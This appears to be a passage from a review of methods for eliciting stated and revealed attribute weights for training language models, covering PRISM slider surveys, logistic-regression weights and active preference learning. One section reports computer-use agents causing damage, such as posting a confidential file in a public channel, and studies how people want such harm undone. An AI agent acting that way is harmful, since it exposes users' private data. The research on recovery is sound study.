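Monat proposes a fixed scale for each attribute, so that raters don't have to adjust their weights to the range of available options. The rater says once, from her own experience, what counts as terrible and what counts as excellent, and these become 0 and 10. She then gives each attribute a weight for how important it is. If the available options barely differ on an attribute, their scores barely differ too, so its weight can stay the same.

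In one experiment, 42 people evaluated three cars priced at $22,900, $23,000 and $23,100. The most expensive was clearly the best on fuel economy, performance and style. The middle car was slightly better than the cheapest on fuel economy and style, and cost $100 more. With swing weights, the cheapest car ranked above the middle one for 6 of the 42 participants, and with fixed scales this happened for none. Two-thirds of the participants preferred simply stating each attribute's importance, and about a fifth preferred swing weighting.

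These results are less decisive than they look. Monat designed the cases to expose failures of swing weighting, and he counted the answer he expected as correct. But a buyer who would rather have the $100 than one more mile per gallon and a point of style hasn't made a mistake. The weights themselves are better evidence. Among people whose two sets of weights led to different preferences between the cars, the median weight on price fell only from 0.36 as a plain importance rating to 0.33 as a swing weight, even though the price range had shrunk from about $10,000 to $200.

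Fixed scales also have a weakness, because each person imagines different endpoints. Monat's participants put a terrible price for a family car anywhere between $22,000 and $60,000, so two of them could give price the same weight and mean very different things. The meaning of "harmful" can vary at least as much, since one rater may be thinking of a rude remark and another of instructions for a bomb. A developer who wants a single preference vector for all prompts would do better to define both ends of each scale, with an example response for each, and show them to every rater before asking about importance.

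Some analysts argue that safety stops mattering in the choice between bridge designs once every design far exceeds the standard. Monat replies that safety still matters enormously to the people choosing, and only the small differences in safety between the designs don't. Both camps would pick the same bridge, but a rater who hears that safety has a weight of 0.02 will probably object, and a developer who publishes that number will have to explain it.

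### Splitting an attribute

The list of attributes also affects the weights. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) reports that earlier experiments suggested an attribute gets more total weight when the analyst splits it into parts, an effect called splitting bias. One explanation is that people start from equal weights and adjust too little. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* develops this explanation into a model for correcting the weights.

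For example, a rater who thinks helpfulness and harmlessness matter equally gives each 50 points out of 100. The developer then replaces helpfulness with correctness, completeness and clarity. Equal weights would give each of the four attributes 25 points, so the three parts of helpfulness would have 75 in total. If she starts from equal weights and adjusts only halfway back to her original split, those parts keep 62.5 points and harmlessness falls from 50 to 37.5 because the list changed.

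Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen object that earlier studies relied on averages over large groups. Averages drift towards equal weights whatever the individuals do, so they can't show that any particular person is biased. This is a fair point about psychology, but it is less reassuring for a developer who plans to average the raters anyway, since the list of attributes will still affect the averages.

The effect is large enough to be a concern for anyone using lists like NVIDIA's, where helpfulness and correctness measured almost the same thing. When two attributes overlap, raters can weight the same underlying quality twice.

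### Round numbers and repeated answers

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's 1997 experiment shows most clearly how people use the numbers. Its 407 participants, mostly students, each thought of three jobs they might take and chose two to five attributes, such as salary. They then weighted the attributes using five methods, in random order, that are all supposed to measure the same thing. The table shows the average ratio between the weights of the top two attributes for two groups of participants, and what that ratio would mean if there were only two attributes.

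| Method | Group using the usual 1-to-9 scale | Group using a "balanced" scale | Weights implied in the 1-to-9 group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise ratios | 3.76 | 2.17 | 0.79 and 0.21 |
| Least important attribute gets 10 points | 1.56 | 1.46 | 0.61 and 0.39 |
| Direct rating | 1.45 | 1.33 | 0.59 and 0.41 |
| Swing weighting | 1.45 | 1.35 | 0.59 and 0.41 |
| Trade-off questions | 1.36 | 1.37 | 0.58 and 0.42 |

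The two groups differed only in the numbers assigned to the words on the pairwise scale. "Strongly more important" counted as 5 on the usual scale and 2.33 on the balanced one. If people had meant the numbers, the second group should have used stronger words to express the same ratios, but both groups used the words about equally often. People seem to have picked the phrase that felt right without regard to its number.

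Something similar happened in the other formats. When the least important attribute started at 10 points, 44% of people used only multiples of ten, and in swing weighting 62% did. Very few went outside the range from 10 to 100. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen suspect that many people use numbers mainly to show the order of the attributes. If so, the 40 points for brevity in the earlier example may show little more than that brevity came second, clearly behind the first attribute, and the weight of 0.29 is far too precise.

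Cross-checks didn't make the trade-off questions reliable. People contradicted themselves more as the number of attributes rose. Only 36 of 373 participants gave perfectly consistent trade-offs, and all 36 had declared their attributes equally important. Another 35 gave an answer implying that an attribute they had chosen themselves had no weight.

Even so, 69% of people had the same top job under all five methods. But there were only three jobs to choose from, and the scores for them came from the participants' own ratings. A language model chooses among far more possible responses, and training pushes it towards those that score highest under the weights, so small errors in the weights can matter more.

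Another way to test a format is to ask the same question twice. *Testing the reliability of weight elicitation methods* (Bottomley, Doyle and Green, 2000) had people state weights twice, either by direct rating or by dividing 100 points. When each person's two sets of weights were applied to simulated options, the same option won 88% of the time with direct rating and 74% with point allocation. People also liked direct rating better. A follow-up, *A comparison of three weight elicitation methods* (Bottomley and Doyle, 2001), found that starting from 10 points for the least important attribute gave the same winner only 75% of the time. People preferred direct rating, or starting from 100 for the most important attribute.

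This is an advantage for direct rating, but ratings can be repeatable without being informative. If a format led everyone to mark every attribute at 90, it would score close to 100% on this test, and the developer would learn nothing from it.

van Til and colleagues looked at how well formats separate one attribute from another. Each of their 60 students weighted the 14 criteria on a five-point scale and then in one other format, or the other way round. (Some used the five-point scale again with the criteria grouped.) Equal weights would have been 0.07 each. The average gap between a person's highest and lowest weight was 0.156 with pairwise ratios, 0.100 with point allocation, 0.091 with the five-point scale and 0.076 with best-worst scaling. For the group as a whole, the formats gave similar weights, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.97. For individuals, the correlations were only 0.43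 to 0.66.

Going by this evidence, which comes from groups of 15 students, the format probably matters little to a developer who wants one vector of weights for everybody, but it does matter to one who wants to personalise a model. Some of the agreement between groups also comes, again, from the drift towards equal weights.

Most students preferred pairwise ratios or ranking with points to the five-point scale, and 87% preferred the five-point scale to best-worst scaling. Monat's participants preferred plain importance ratings to swing weights. People seem to dislike formats where they can't see the overall result of their answers, but they don't reliably prefer the easiest format.

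### The PRISM survey

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is the largest attempt to collect stated weights for language models, and it used the simplest format. It recruited 1,500 people in late 2023 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They were born in 75 countries, and the sample included groups matched to the census in the UK and the US. The sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people, and everyone had to speak English.

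Participants first completed a survey and then talked to language models. In the survey, they gave their background and a short description of their values. They also wrote instructions for an AI model in their own words, which often mentioned factuality, professionalism, humanness and harmlessness. To rate importance, they moved a slider from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly agree" for statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". The software recorded the position as a number from 0 to 100 but hid it so that people wouldn't anchor on particular numbers. Hiding the number probably also prevented the rounding to tens that Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen saw.

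Each person answered these questions once, before any conversation. They then had up to about six conversations: two on any topic, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the highest-rated model. Afterwards, participants rated how well the highest-rated answer had done on the same attributes, and how much each attribute had mattered in choosing it. Unlike NVIDIA, Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines about what a good answer looks like, because they wanted to record disagreement. This design makes it possible to compare the attributes people say matter to them with the ones their ratings reward.

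In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tabulate the answers of the 1,396 participants whose conversations they analysed. The last two columns below show two ways of turning the averages into weights.

| Attribute | Average slider position | Standard deviation | Weight, dividing by the total | Weight, counting from the midpoint of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 89.6 | 14.3 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
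| Factuality | 88.7 | 16.2 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Fluency | 86.8 | 16.2 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Safety | 80.5 | 25.1 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Diversity | 76.0 | 19.8 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Creativity | 69.8 | 22.2 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Values | 54.2 | 26.3 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The seven averages sum to 545.6. Dividing each by that total gives weights between 0.10 and 0.16, when equal weighting would give 0.14. A developer who trained on these weights would be using close to a plain average of the seven scores. The largest weight is only 1.65 times the smallest, and reward models' units can easily differ by more than that.

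These ratings don't show that people think all seven attributes matter about equally. The scale measures agreement with a statement, so a person can strongly agree that factuality is important and that fluency is too, without having to choose between them. Dividing by the total also treats "Strongly disagree" as zero weight. One could just as well set zero at the midpoint, where a person neither agrees nor disagrees. The weights would then run from 0.02 to 0.20, and the "values" attribute would count for almost nothing. We can't determine from the answers which zero is right.

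The weights here also depend on which attributes the survey lists. Helpfulness, factuality and fluency together get 0.49 of the weight. If the survey had replaced them with a single item for answer quality, and people had rated it at the average of those three, quality would get 0.24 and safety would rise from 0.15 to 0.22. This would happen even if raters were unbiased, because each weight is a slider rating divided by the sum of all the ratings.

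The statements also don't give a range. A participant who puts safety at 95 may be imagining a model that helps people build weapons, while the responses the developer wants to weigh may all be harmless or nearly harmless. Parnell and Trainor (2009) say that many analysts in other fields who don't know the mathematics also assess weights by importance alone, without considering the range.

### Rescaling within each person

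Averages hide a lot of variation between people. Some use the whole slider and others keep everything above 80, perhaps because they feel strongly about everything or because they tend to agree with statements. Chen, Zheng and Zhu therefore ipsatized each person's answers, meaning they subtracted that person's average and divided by that person's standard deviation. The resulting scores show how far above or below their own average a person rated each attribute, in standard deviations.

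A rater who marks helpfulness at 95, safety at 90 and creativity at 85 has an average of 90 and a standard deviation of 5, so her rescaled scores are 1, 0 and −1. Another rater who marks them at 90, 50 and 10 has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 40, but he gets the same rescaled scores.

The rescaling has separated attributes that were bunched together near the top of her slider, but it has also removed the difference between her ratings and his. He thinks creativity hardly matters, while she thinks it matters a great deal, only slightly less than the others. If her three marks had been 91, 90 and 89, which might only reflect an unsteady hand on the mouse, the scores would still be 1, 0 and −1. People who gave every attribute the same mark have no spread to divide by, so Chen, Zheng and Zhu had to leave 33 such participants out of these analyses, although those participants may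 have meant that all the attributes matter equally.

The rescaled scores aren't a preference vector either, since some are negative and they always sum to zero. Using them directly as weights would reward her model for being uncreative. Chen, Zheng and Zhu instead use them to test whether people who rank an attribute higher also reward it more, and they report the raw answers alongside.

A developer who wanted weights would have to convert the scores, for example by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. That gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Dividing the scores by 3 first gives 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23. Both sets of weights keep her order, but they differ in how much creativity they imply she would give up for safety, and the sliders didn't measure that trade-off.

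## Inferring weights from the choices raters make

A rater's choices can show how much creativity she would give up for safety, which an importance slider can't. If she usually picks the safer of two responses when the other is more creative, she gives safety more weight, and how often she does this gives some idea of how much more. Analysts estimate these revealed weights from such choices or from ratings of actual responses, so the rater never has to put a number on importance.

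### The weighted choice model

The usual method puts a weighted sum inside the Bradley-Terry formula. The chance that a rater prefers response A to response B then depends on how far apart the two are on each attribute:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta_1 d_1 + \beta_2 d_2 + \dots + \beta_n d_n\big)$$

Here d₁ is A's score on the first attribute minus B's, and the coefficient β₁ measures how much a one-point difference on that attribute affects the choice. An attribute drops out when the responses tie on it. Given the score differences and the observed choices, logistic regression finds the coefficients that make those choices as probable as possible.

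When the responses in each pair differ on only one attribute, its coefficient can be found with a calculator. Suppose a rater compares 100 pairs in which one response is a point more helpful and otherwise the same, and she picks the more helpful one 86 times. The odds are 86 to 14, and the coefficient for helpfulness is their natural logarithm, 1.8. In another 100 pairs, one response is a point better on brevity and otherwise the same. She picks it 65 times, so the coefficient for brevity is 0.6. Real pairs differ on several attributes at once, so a program starts from a guess, predicts every choice and adjusts the coefficients until its predictions match how much better the chosen responses were on each attribute.

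Dividing the first rater's coefficients, 1.8 for helpfulness and 0.6 for brevity, by their total gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25. A second rater with coefficients of 0.9 and 0.3 has the same weights but chooses less consistently. When A is one point more helpful and B is one point better on brevity, the first rater's sum is 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2, so she picks A 77% of the time. The second rater's sum is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so he picks A only 65% of the time. The weights depend on the ratio of the coefficients, while larger coefficients mean more consistent choices. A third rater with coefficients of 0.18 and 0.06 would also have weights of 0.75 and 0.25, but he would pick A 53% of the time, which is close to chance.

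If a rater is perfectly consistent, scaling up all the coefficients always fits her choices better, so no finite estimate is best, and a range of ratios between coefficients may fit equally well. Analysts usually get an estimate by penalizing large coefficients, but the penalty then influences the weights.

Estimates from a few hundred choices are also rough. With the 200 comparisons above, the 95% interval for the weight on helpfulness is about 0.6 to 0.9. PRISM's participants had up to about six conversations each, so weights estimated for a single participant will be even rougher.

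Units matter as much here as they do for stated weights. In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) had a language model score responses on 13 attributes, then fitted the coefficients to people's choices. Before fitting, they rescaled each score to have a variance of 1 in the training data, so a coefficient gives the effect of one standard deviation instead of one point. Suppose the responses our first rater compares have a standard deviation of half a point on helpfulness and two points on brevity. Rescaling changes her coefficients to 0.9 and 1.2, and her weights from 0.75 and 0.25 to 0.43 and 0.57. Brevity now comes first only because the responses vary more in brevity.

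### Overlapping and missing attributes

Logistic regression can separate the effects of two attributes only if the attributes sometimes vary independently. Correctness and helpfulness rarely did in HelpSteer2, where their scores had a correlation of 0.943. A correlation of r between two attributes multiplies the variance of each coefficient by 1/(1 − r²). If the differences between responses are as correlated as the scores, the variance is about nine times larger and the standard error triples. A coefficient of 0.9 with a standard error of 0.2 is clearly positive, but with a standard error of 0.6 it could plausibly be anything from −0.3 to 2.1.

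When two attributes nearly duplicate each other, raters' choices still give an estimate of their combined weight that is at least as precise as it would be without the overlap. A developer can learn, for example, that correctness and helpfulness together have 80% of the weight, without learning how to divide it between them.

Go and colleagues advise choosing diverse attributes that don't overlap much, though their own list includes both "readability" and "easy to understand". They also add a penalty so that the regression keeps only the most important attributes, and when two are near-duplicates, chance can determine which one it keeps. The model's predictions were still stable. When they fitted it twice on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons, the two versions scored the same responses more similarly than two ordinary reward models did. But as with NVIDIA's weights for correctness and helpfulness,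 this doesn't show that the weights themselves are stable.

Leaving out an attribute is worse, since more data won't correct the error. Suppose a rater has a coefficient of 1 on both correctness and length, but the analyst records only correctness. In half the pairs, the response that is a point more correct is also a point longer, and the rater picks it 88% of the time. In the other half, the lengths are equal, and she picks the more correct response 73% of the time. Overall, she picks the more correct response 81% of the time, so the analyst reports a coefficient of 1.42 for correctness instead of 1. Training a model on that weight would treat part of her preference for length as a preference for correctness.

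If length is unrelated to correctness, the more correct response is longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half, and the error goes the other way. The rater picks the more correct response 88% of the time when it is longer and 50% when it is shorter, or 69% overall, so the coefficient comes out at 0.80. She looks less consistent than she is because she is also responding to length, which the analyst didn't record. The size of the coefficients therefore reflects how well the attribute list explains a rater's choices, which depends only partly on her reliability.

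Go and colleagues found that adding response length helped on one of their two datasets. In robotics, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, used a neural network to learn an extra attribute from the same comparisons, alongside hand-written ones for driving. The learned attribute improved predictions of people's choices and differed between users. Because it has no name, researchers can't ask users how much of it they want.

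### Choosing which pairs to show

In conjoint analysis, market researchers avoid correlations between attributes by building the options themselves. Three attributes with two levels each give eight possible combinations. Showing each combination equally often makes the attributes uncorrelated, so the analyst can estimate each weight separately.

Even then, many pairs reveal little about how a rater makes trade-offs. In 19 of the 28 possible pairs, one option is at least as good as the other on every attribute, so a rater who makes no mistakes will pick it whatever her weights are. She has to trade one attribute against another only in the other nine pairs.

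Conjoint designs work well for products like laptops, because the researcher can freely set the price and battery life. It's harder to write a response that is full of errors and still very helpful. Hosking and colleagues came close to a conjoint design when they used hidden instructions to vary the tone of responses, and a developer could do the same for length or formatting. For attributes that are hard to vary this way, the developer can search existing responses for pairs in which one is more correct and the other more helpful, and show raters more of those pairs.

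The other approach is to choose each question based on the answers so far. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, did this for self-driving cars. A person sees two trajectories the car could follow and says which is better. The method assumes that she scores each trajectory by a weighted sum of its features, and it keeps a probability for every possible set of weights. It picks the next pair whose answer will remove the most volume from the space of weights that remain plausible.

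With two attributes, each answer to a well-chosen question halves the range of possible weights. Take a pair of responses that tie when helpfulness has a weight of 0.5. If the rater picks the more helpful one, her weight on helpfulness is above 0.5, and the next pair should tie at 0.75. Five answers narrow the range to about 0.03. Randomly chosen pairs would often tie at weights she has already ruled out, so her answers to them would be useless. Because people make mistakes, the method lowers the probability of weights that conflict with an answer instead of ruling them out. Sadigh and colleagues proved a bound on the number of questions needed, found that their method converged faster than methods that didn't choose their questions, and then tried it on real people.

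*APReL* (2021), which presents a software library for these methods, reports that the volume removal problem is ill-posed and has known failure cases. Volume removal favours questions whose answers are hardest to predict, so it rates a choice between two identical options as ideal, although the answer teaches nothing about the rater's weights. An alternative, information gain, counts only the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the weights and ignores the uncertainty a torn rater would have anyway. In tests with simulated users, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) found that information gain needed fewer questions than volume removal. Letting users answer "About Equal" greatly improved volume removal, but information gain still learned faster.

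*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) points out that different weights can lead to the same best behaviour, so questions that only distinguish between those weights are wasted. Suppose a model has only two candidate responses, and they score equally when the weight on one attribute is 0.56. Weights of 0.6 and 0.9 then favour the same response, so the developer doesn't need to know which one the rater holds. A language model has far more responses to choose from, so a difference in weights is more likely to change which response is best. The paper also recommends asking about pairs that people can easily tell apart, since they make fewer mistakes on them.

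The robotics results are weaker evidence of precision than they look. *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (2019) scores its estimates by their cosine similarity to the true weights, so a perfect match scores 1. If the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25, estimates of 0.60 and 0.40 score 0.96, yet an error of 0.15 can easily change which response wins. The paper's 100 test cases used randomly generated weights and involved no people.

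All these methods assume a weighted sum. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, drop this assumption. They start from a set of finished solutions to a problem with several goals and try to find the one a person likes best. They model the person's preferences with a Gaussian process, a flexible curve with a margin of uncertainty at every point, which can represent someone who prefers a balanced compromise that no weighted sum would pick. At each step the program shows the person the solution with the highest expected improvement over the best so far. It shows only achievable solutions, because others might raise false hopes.

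Zintgraf and colleagues compared several kinds of question. In the pairwise version, the person compares each new option with the winner so far. If the first of six options is the best, the five comparisons establish only that it beats the other five. In the ranking version, the person inserts each new option into an ordered list. This also produces five comparisons, between neighbours in the list, but they give the order of all six. Ranking led to better models of people's preferences, and participants liked it most. It also helped to start by assuming a weighted sum with equal weights and drop that assumption after a few answers. They worked with the city of Amsterdam to apply the method to traffic regulation.

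Their method finds a person's favourite solution without producing a preference vector, which is fine for one decision about traffic lights. A developer who wants a model to handle new prompts still needs a rule that applies to them, and weights are the simplest one.

### Weights for undoing harm

Language models that operate computers sometimes do damage, such as posting a confidential file in a public channel. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, used revealed weights to study what people want an agent to do after causing such damage. They had a language model write 775 scenarios and several recovery plans for each. Twenty people with programming skills first explained, in their own words, why they preferred one plan to another, and the team sorted their reasons into eight attributes.

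A further 230 raters judged about five pairs of plans each. They scored both plans in each pair from 1 to 5 on all eight attributes, then said which plan they would want if the harm had happened to them. The resulting 1,130 judgements went into a logistic regression. The last column gives the chance that a rater picks a plan that scores one point higher than the other on the given attribute and the same on the rest.

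| Attribute | Coefficient | 95% interval | Chance of picking the higher-scoring plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.258 | 0.11 to 0.41 | 56% |
| Focus on the core problem | 0.249 | 0.09 to 0.41 | 56% |
| Avoiding side harms | 0.089 | −0.10 to 0.28 | 52% |
| Communication | 0.086 | −0.05 to 0.23 | 52% |
| Respect for user choice | 0.054 | −0.10 to 0.21 | 51% |
| Likelihood of success | −0.023 | −0.21 to 0.16 | 49% |
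| Long-term resolution | −0.082 | −0.22 to 0.06 | 48% |
| Comprehensiveness | −0.319 | −0.52 to −0.12 | 42% |

Li and colleagues conclude that people want quick, targeted fixes, even if they are less thorough. The coefficients for speed and focus are clearly positive. Five of the eight coefficients are indistinguishable from zero, but those attributes may still matter. For example, the interval for avoiding side harms includes 0.258, the estimate for speed, so avoiding side harms might matter just as much.

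Two of the results are hard to believe as they stand. One suggests that people don't care whether a plan is likely to work, which would be strange. The other, a negative coefficient on comprehensiveness, means that between two equally fast and equally focused plans, people prefer the one that fixes less. Li and colleagues suggest that thorough plans seemed complex or slow, but speed was already in the regression, so slowness should have lowered the speed score instead. One possible explanation is that the same person scored all eight attributes in one sitting and may not have separated them cleanly. Another is that length wasn't on the list, and thorough plans probably take longer to read.

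The coefficients are also small. A plan that scores one point higher than its rival on speed and focus but one point lower on comprehensiveness wins only 70% of the time. This could be because raters want different things or because they rate carelessly. When two raters judged the same 130 pairs, Cohen's kappa was 0.15, which corresponds to picking the same plan about 57% of the time if both plans were equally popular.

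Li and colleagues also tested whether weights change with the situation. A topic model, a program that sorts texts by the words they share, described each scenario as a mixture of ten topics. For each attribute, the team then fitted a regression in which the coefficient could shift with the topic:

$$\text{coefficient} = \beta + \gamma_1 t_1 + \gamma_2 t_2 + \dots + \gamma_{10} t_{10}$$

where t₁ is the share of the first topic in the scenario and γ₁ is that topic's effect. Communication had an effect of 0.31 in scenarios about giving people access to systems, 0.21 in those about mental health support and −0.12 in those about social media engagement. User choice mattered most for mental health (0.26) and speed for urban routing (0.24). Comprehensiveness and side harms showed no reliable shifts.

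These shifts are large compared with the coefficients in the table. Suppose one plan scores two points higher on communication than another. The log-odds of it being chosen would be 0.87 higher in an access scenario than in a social media one, enough to turn an even choice into a 70% preference. A single preference vector for all prompts could not represent this difference.

The topic effects only make sense relative to one another, though. A scenario's topic shares sum to one, so adding 0.1 to β and subtracting 0.1 from every γ leaves all the predictions unchanged. This explains why all ten topics appear to raise the importance of focus, by between 0.12 and 0.40. The meaningful finding is that focus counts for about 0.28 more in scenarios about cloud energy than in those about community platforms. Each of these regressions also included only one of the eight attributes. Likelihood of success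 has positive effects for nine of the ten topics, although its coefficient was about zero when all eight attributes were included together. Its positive effects may reflect the influence of the omitted attributes.

The team then trained a small reward model on the choices, without the attribute scores, and used it to pick the best of ten plans for an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across 50 tasks, people preferred this agent to the plain one about 67% of the time, compared with 61% for an agent whose plans GPT-4.1 chose using the written list of attributes. Li and colleagues suggest that the reward model did better because it learned how weights vary with context. That may be so, but it may also have learned other things that influenced the raters' choices, and nobody tested an agent that used the fitted weights.

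### Choosing under a given weight vector

Another way to use choices is to fix the weights in advance. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show a judge two short stretches of behaviour and a weight vector, and ask which stretch is better under those weights. The judge can also answer that neither is better. Since the weights are already known, the method uses the choices to learn the attribute scores instead, with a reward model that has one output per attribute. It then trains a policy that accepts any weight vector, much like the language models that take percentages in the prompt.

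The judge was a program, and no people took part. It had access to the true scores, multiplied them by the weights and picked the option with the larger total. In each round it compared 300 pairs under ten weight vectors each, giving 3,000 answers. The tasks were simulations, including a submarine that trades treasure against time, an energy storage system and a car on a three-lane highway. On average over all weights, the trained policies did about as well as baseline policies trained on the true scores, and better on the energy and highway tasks. Mu and colleagues attribute this to preferences being a more flexible guide, but the better results on a few simulated tasks may just reflect unstable training of the baseline.

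A bigger concern is that a person may not be able to do the judge's job. To answer "Which response is better if helpfulness counts for 70% and harmlessness for 30%?", she would have to score both responses on both attributes, multiply by the weights and add. She would also need to know what a point of each attribute means, information that the program had and she doesn't. People who use numbers mainly to rank attributes would probably read "70%" as "helpfulness comes first".

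Comparing responses is easy when one attribute has all the weight, because raters only have to judge, for example, which response is more helpful. Mu and colleagues prove that answers to these single-attribute questions are enough to find every solution that no other solution beats on all attributes. The answers identify which responses are worth considering, but they don't determine how much of one attribute to trade for another.

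### What comparisons leave undetermined

Collecting attribute scores is expensive, but ordinary comparisons can't replace them because choices alone don't reveal both the attributes and their weights. Each choice depends on the difference between two overall scores, so any number of choices can reveal at most one score per response, up to a constant added to all of them. For example, a weight of 0.8 on a small difference in an attribute produces the same choices as a weight of 0.4 on a difference twice as large.

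In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) worked out how much it would help to let a judge choose from four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they can't be compared. The last answer is for cases where each option is better on something important. In their model, the chance of a clear preference depends on the sum of the differences between the options over all the hidden attributes, and the chance of "can't be compared" rises as those differences become more unequal.

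The sum can be recovered, as it can from ordinary choices. For two attributes, the new option also reveals the separate scores, but with two gaps. The first is that the answers don't show which score belongs to which attribute. A response that is 3 points better on attribute A and 1 point worse on attribute B gets the same answers as one that is 1 point worse on A and 3 points better on B.

The second gap is that raters' choices don't determine the scale of the conflict between attributes. The judge of that response, with its differences of 3 and −1, could be someone reluctant to declare things incomparable. If the differences were instead 2 and 0, the sum would be the same and the conflict half as large, so a judge twice as sensitive to conflict would give exactly the same answers. We therefore can't tell from the answers whether the response is worse on the second attribute or tied.

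With three or more attributes, infinitely many solutions fit the judge's answers. Suppose the true differences between two responses are 3, 0 and 0. Subtracting each difference from two-thirds of their total gives −1, 2 and 2, which have the same sum and spread. Applying this rule to every pair changes none of the judge's answers, but a response that was better on the first attribute and tied on the other two is now worse on the first and better on the other two.

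These theorems assume that the analyst knows how many attributes there are, that each is a weighted sum of known features, and that the judge says "can't be compared" only because the attributes really conflict. People might also say it because they are tired or the prompt is unclear, so the situation is likely to be worse in practice.

Drago and colleagues also examine what happens when a developer trains on the recovered attributes. Errors in the learned conflict distort every weighting except equal weights, which depend only on the sum of the attributes. If the learned conflict is twice as large as the true one, a user who asks for a weight of 0.8 on the first of two attributes gets the behaviour that belongs to 1.1, which isn't a valid weight. Drago and colleagues therefore deliberately err towards a conflict that is too small. If it is half the true size, the user who asks for 0.8 gets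 0.65, or 0.35 if the labels are swapped. Having raters score even a modest sample of responses on named attributes would show which attribute is which and how large the conflict is.

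## Whether stated and revealed weights agree

Collecting enough choices to estimate a person's weights is slow, so a short survey would save developers a lot of work if it could replace those choices. Chen, Zheng and Zhu point out that AI products already have settings pages that ask users to describe what they want, usually in broad terms such as "accurate" or "concise".

The survey is only useful if the weights people state in it predict how they later rate responses. For that to happen, people have to know their own weights, the attribute names have to mean the same thing to them in the survey as when they rate responses, and their weights have to stay roughly the same from one prompt to the next. Psychologists had reasons to doubt all three assumptions long before anyone surveyed people about language models.

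### Evidence from before language models

Psychologists test how well people know their own weights, called self-insight, by comparing the weights a person states with the weights that best fit her judgements of many cases, such as job candidates. According to Chen, Zheng and Zhu, studies going back to Slovic and Lichtenstein's 1971 work found that the two sets match only partly, and that how closely they match depends on how researchers measure it.

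Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people have little direct access to the causes of their judgements, so they report a plausible theory of what should have mattered. The report is right when that theory matches what influenced them. A rater who says she chose a response for its accuracy may well be right, because accuracy is an obvious reason to prefer a response. She is more likely to be wrong when the real influence was something she wouldn't think of, such as the number of headings.

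The meaning of attribute names is a separate problem, which Egon Brunswik's 1952 lens model of judgement helps to explain. In this model, a person can't observe a quality such as intelligence directly, so she infers it from cues she can observe. Similarly, someone judging whether a response is informative infers this from its length, numbers and layout. She may use a different mixture of cues from the one the analyst has in mind, even though both call the quality "informative".

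Researchers use an equation to split the accuracy of such judgements into parts:

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Here r_a is the correlation between a person's judgements and the truth. R_e measures how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth, and R_s measures how well another weighted sum predicts her judgements. G is the correlation between the two weighted sums, and C is the correlation between their prediction errors. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, averaged these numbers over 259 tasks from 78 papers and got 0.81 for G, 0.79 for R_e, 0.80 for R_s and 0.05 for C. With these values the equation gives an r_a of 0.53, close to the average of 0.55.

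R_s, the correlation between a person's judgements and the predictions from the weights that best fit them, limits how well stated weights can explain those judgements. If R_s is 0.80, the best-fitting weights explain 64% of the variance, so even stated weights that matched them exactly would leave 36% unexplained. That 36% comes from inconsistency, from cues nobody recorded, or from people not following a weighted sum.

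Karelaia and Hogarth didn't collect stated weights, so their figures limit how closely stated and revealed weights can match but don't measure the match itself. The exact values are also open to question. The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks instead of 259, and *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* criticizes earlier reviews for not correcting for measurement error.

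Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for it. The same person may therefore form different preferences in a survey about responses in general and in a rating task about one particular response.

### Three ways to measure the same attribute

Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested the match by comparing the PRISM sliders with the ratings that the same 1,396 people gave to 29,347 responses. Since several models answered each opening prompt, they could compare one person's ratings of different answers to the same request. Their regression adds one term to the usual weighted sum:

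$$\text{rating} = \text{conversation average} + \sum_k (\beta_k + \gamma_k S_k)\,x_k + \text{model and position effects} + \text{error}$$

In this formula, x_k is the response's score on attribute k, and β_k is the average weight on that attribute. S_k is the person's stated priority for the attribute relative to her other priorities, taken from the rescaled sliders. γ_k measures how much more weight a person gives to the attribute if she rated it one standard deviation above her own average. If people reward what they say matters, γ_k should be positive.

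The first attempt used text proxies, which are simple measurements software can make from the words of a response. For helpfulness, the proxy was how closely the response resembled the prompt in meaning. Responses one standard deviation higher on this measure were rated 3.69 points higher on the 100-point scale. γ was 0.69, so the difference was about 4.4 points for people who put helpfulness well above their other priorities. That was the clearest of the seven results. The average γ was 0.09, with a p-value of 0.30, so the analysis detected no link between what people said mattered and the text features they rewarded. Randomly reassigning the slider answers to other participants often produced an average nearly as large.

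This result could mean that people don't know what they want, or that the software measured the wrong thing. Its proxy for factuality was the share of numbers and capitalised words in the text, which doesn't measure whether a claim is true. Chen, Zheng and Zhu therefore measured each attribute in two more ways.

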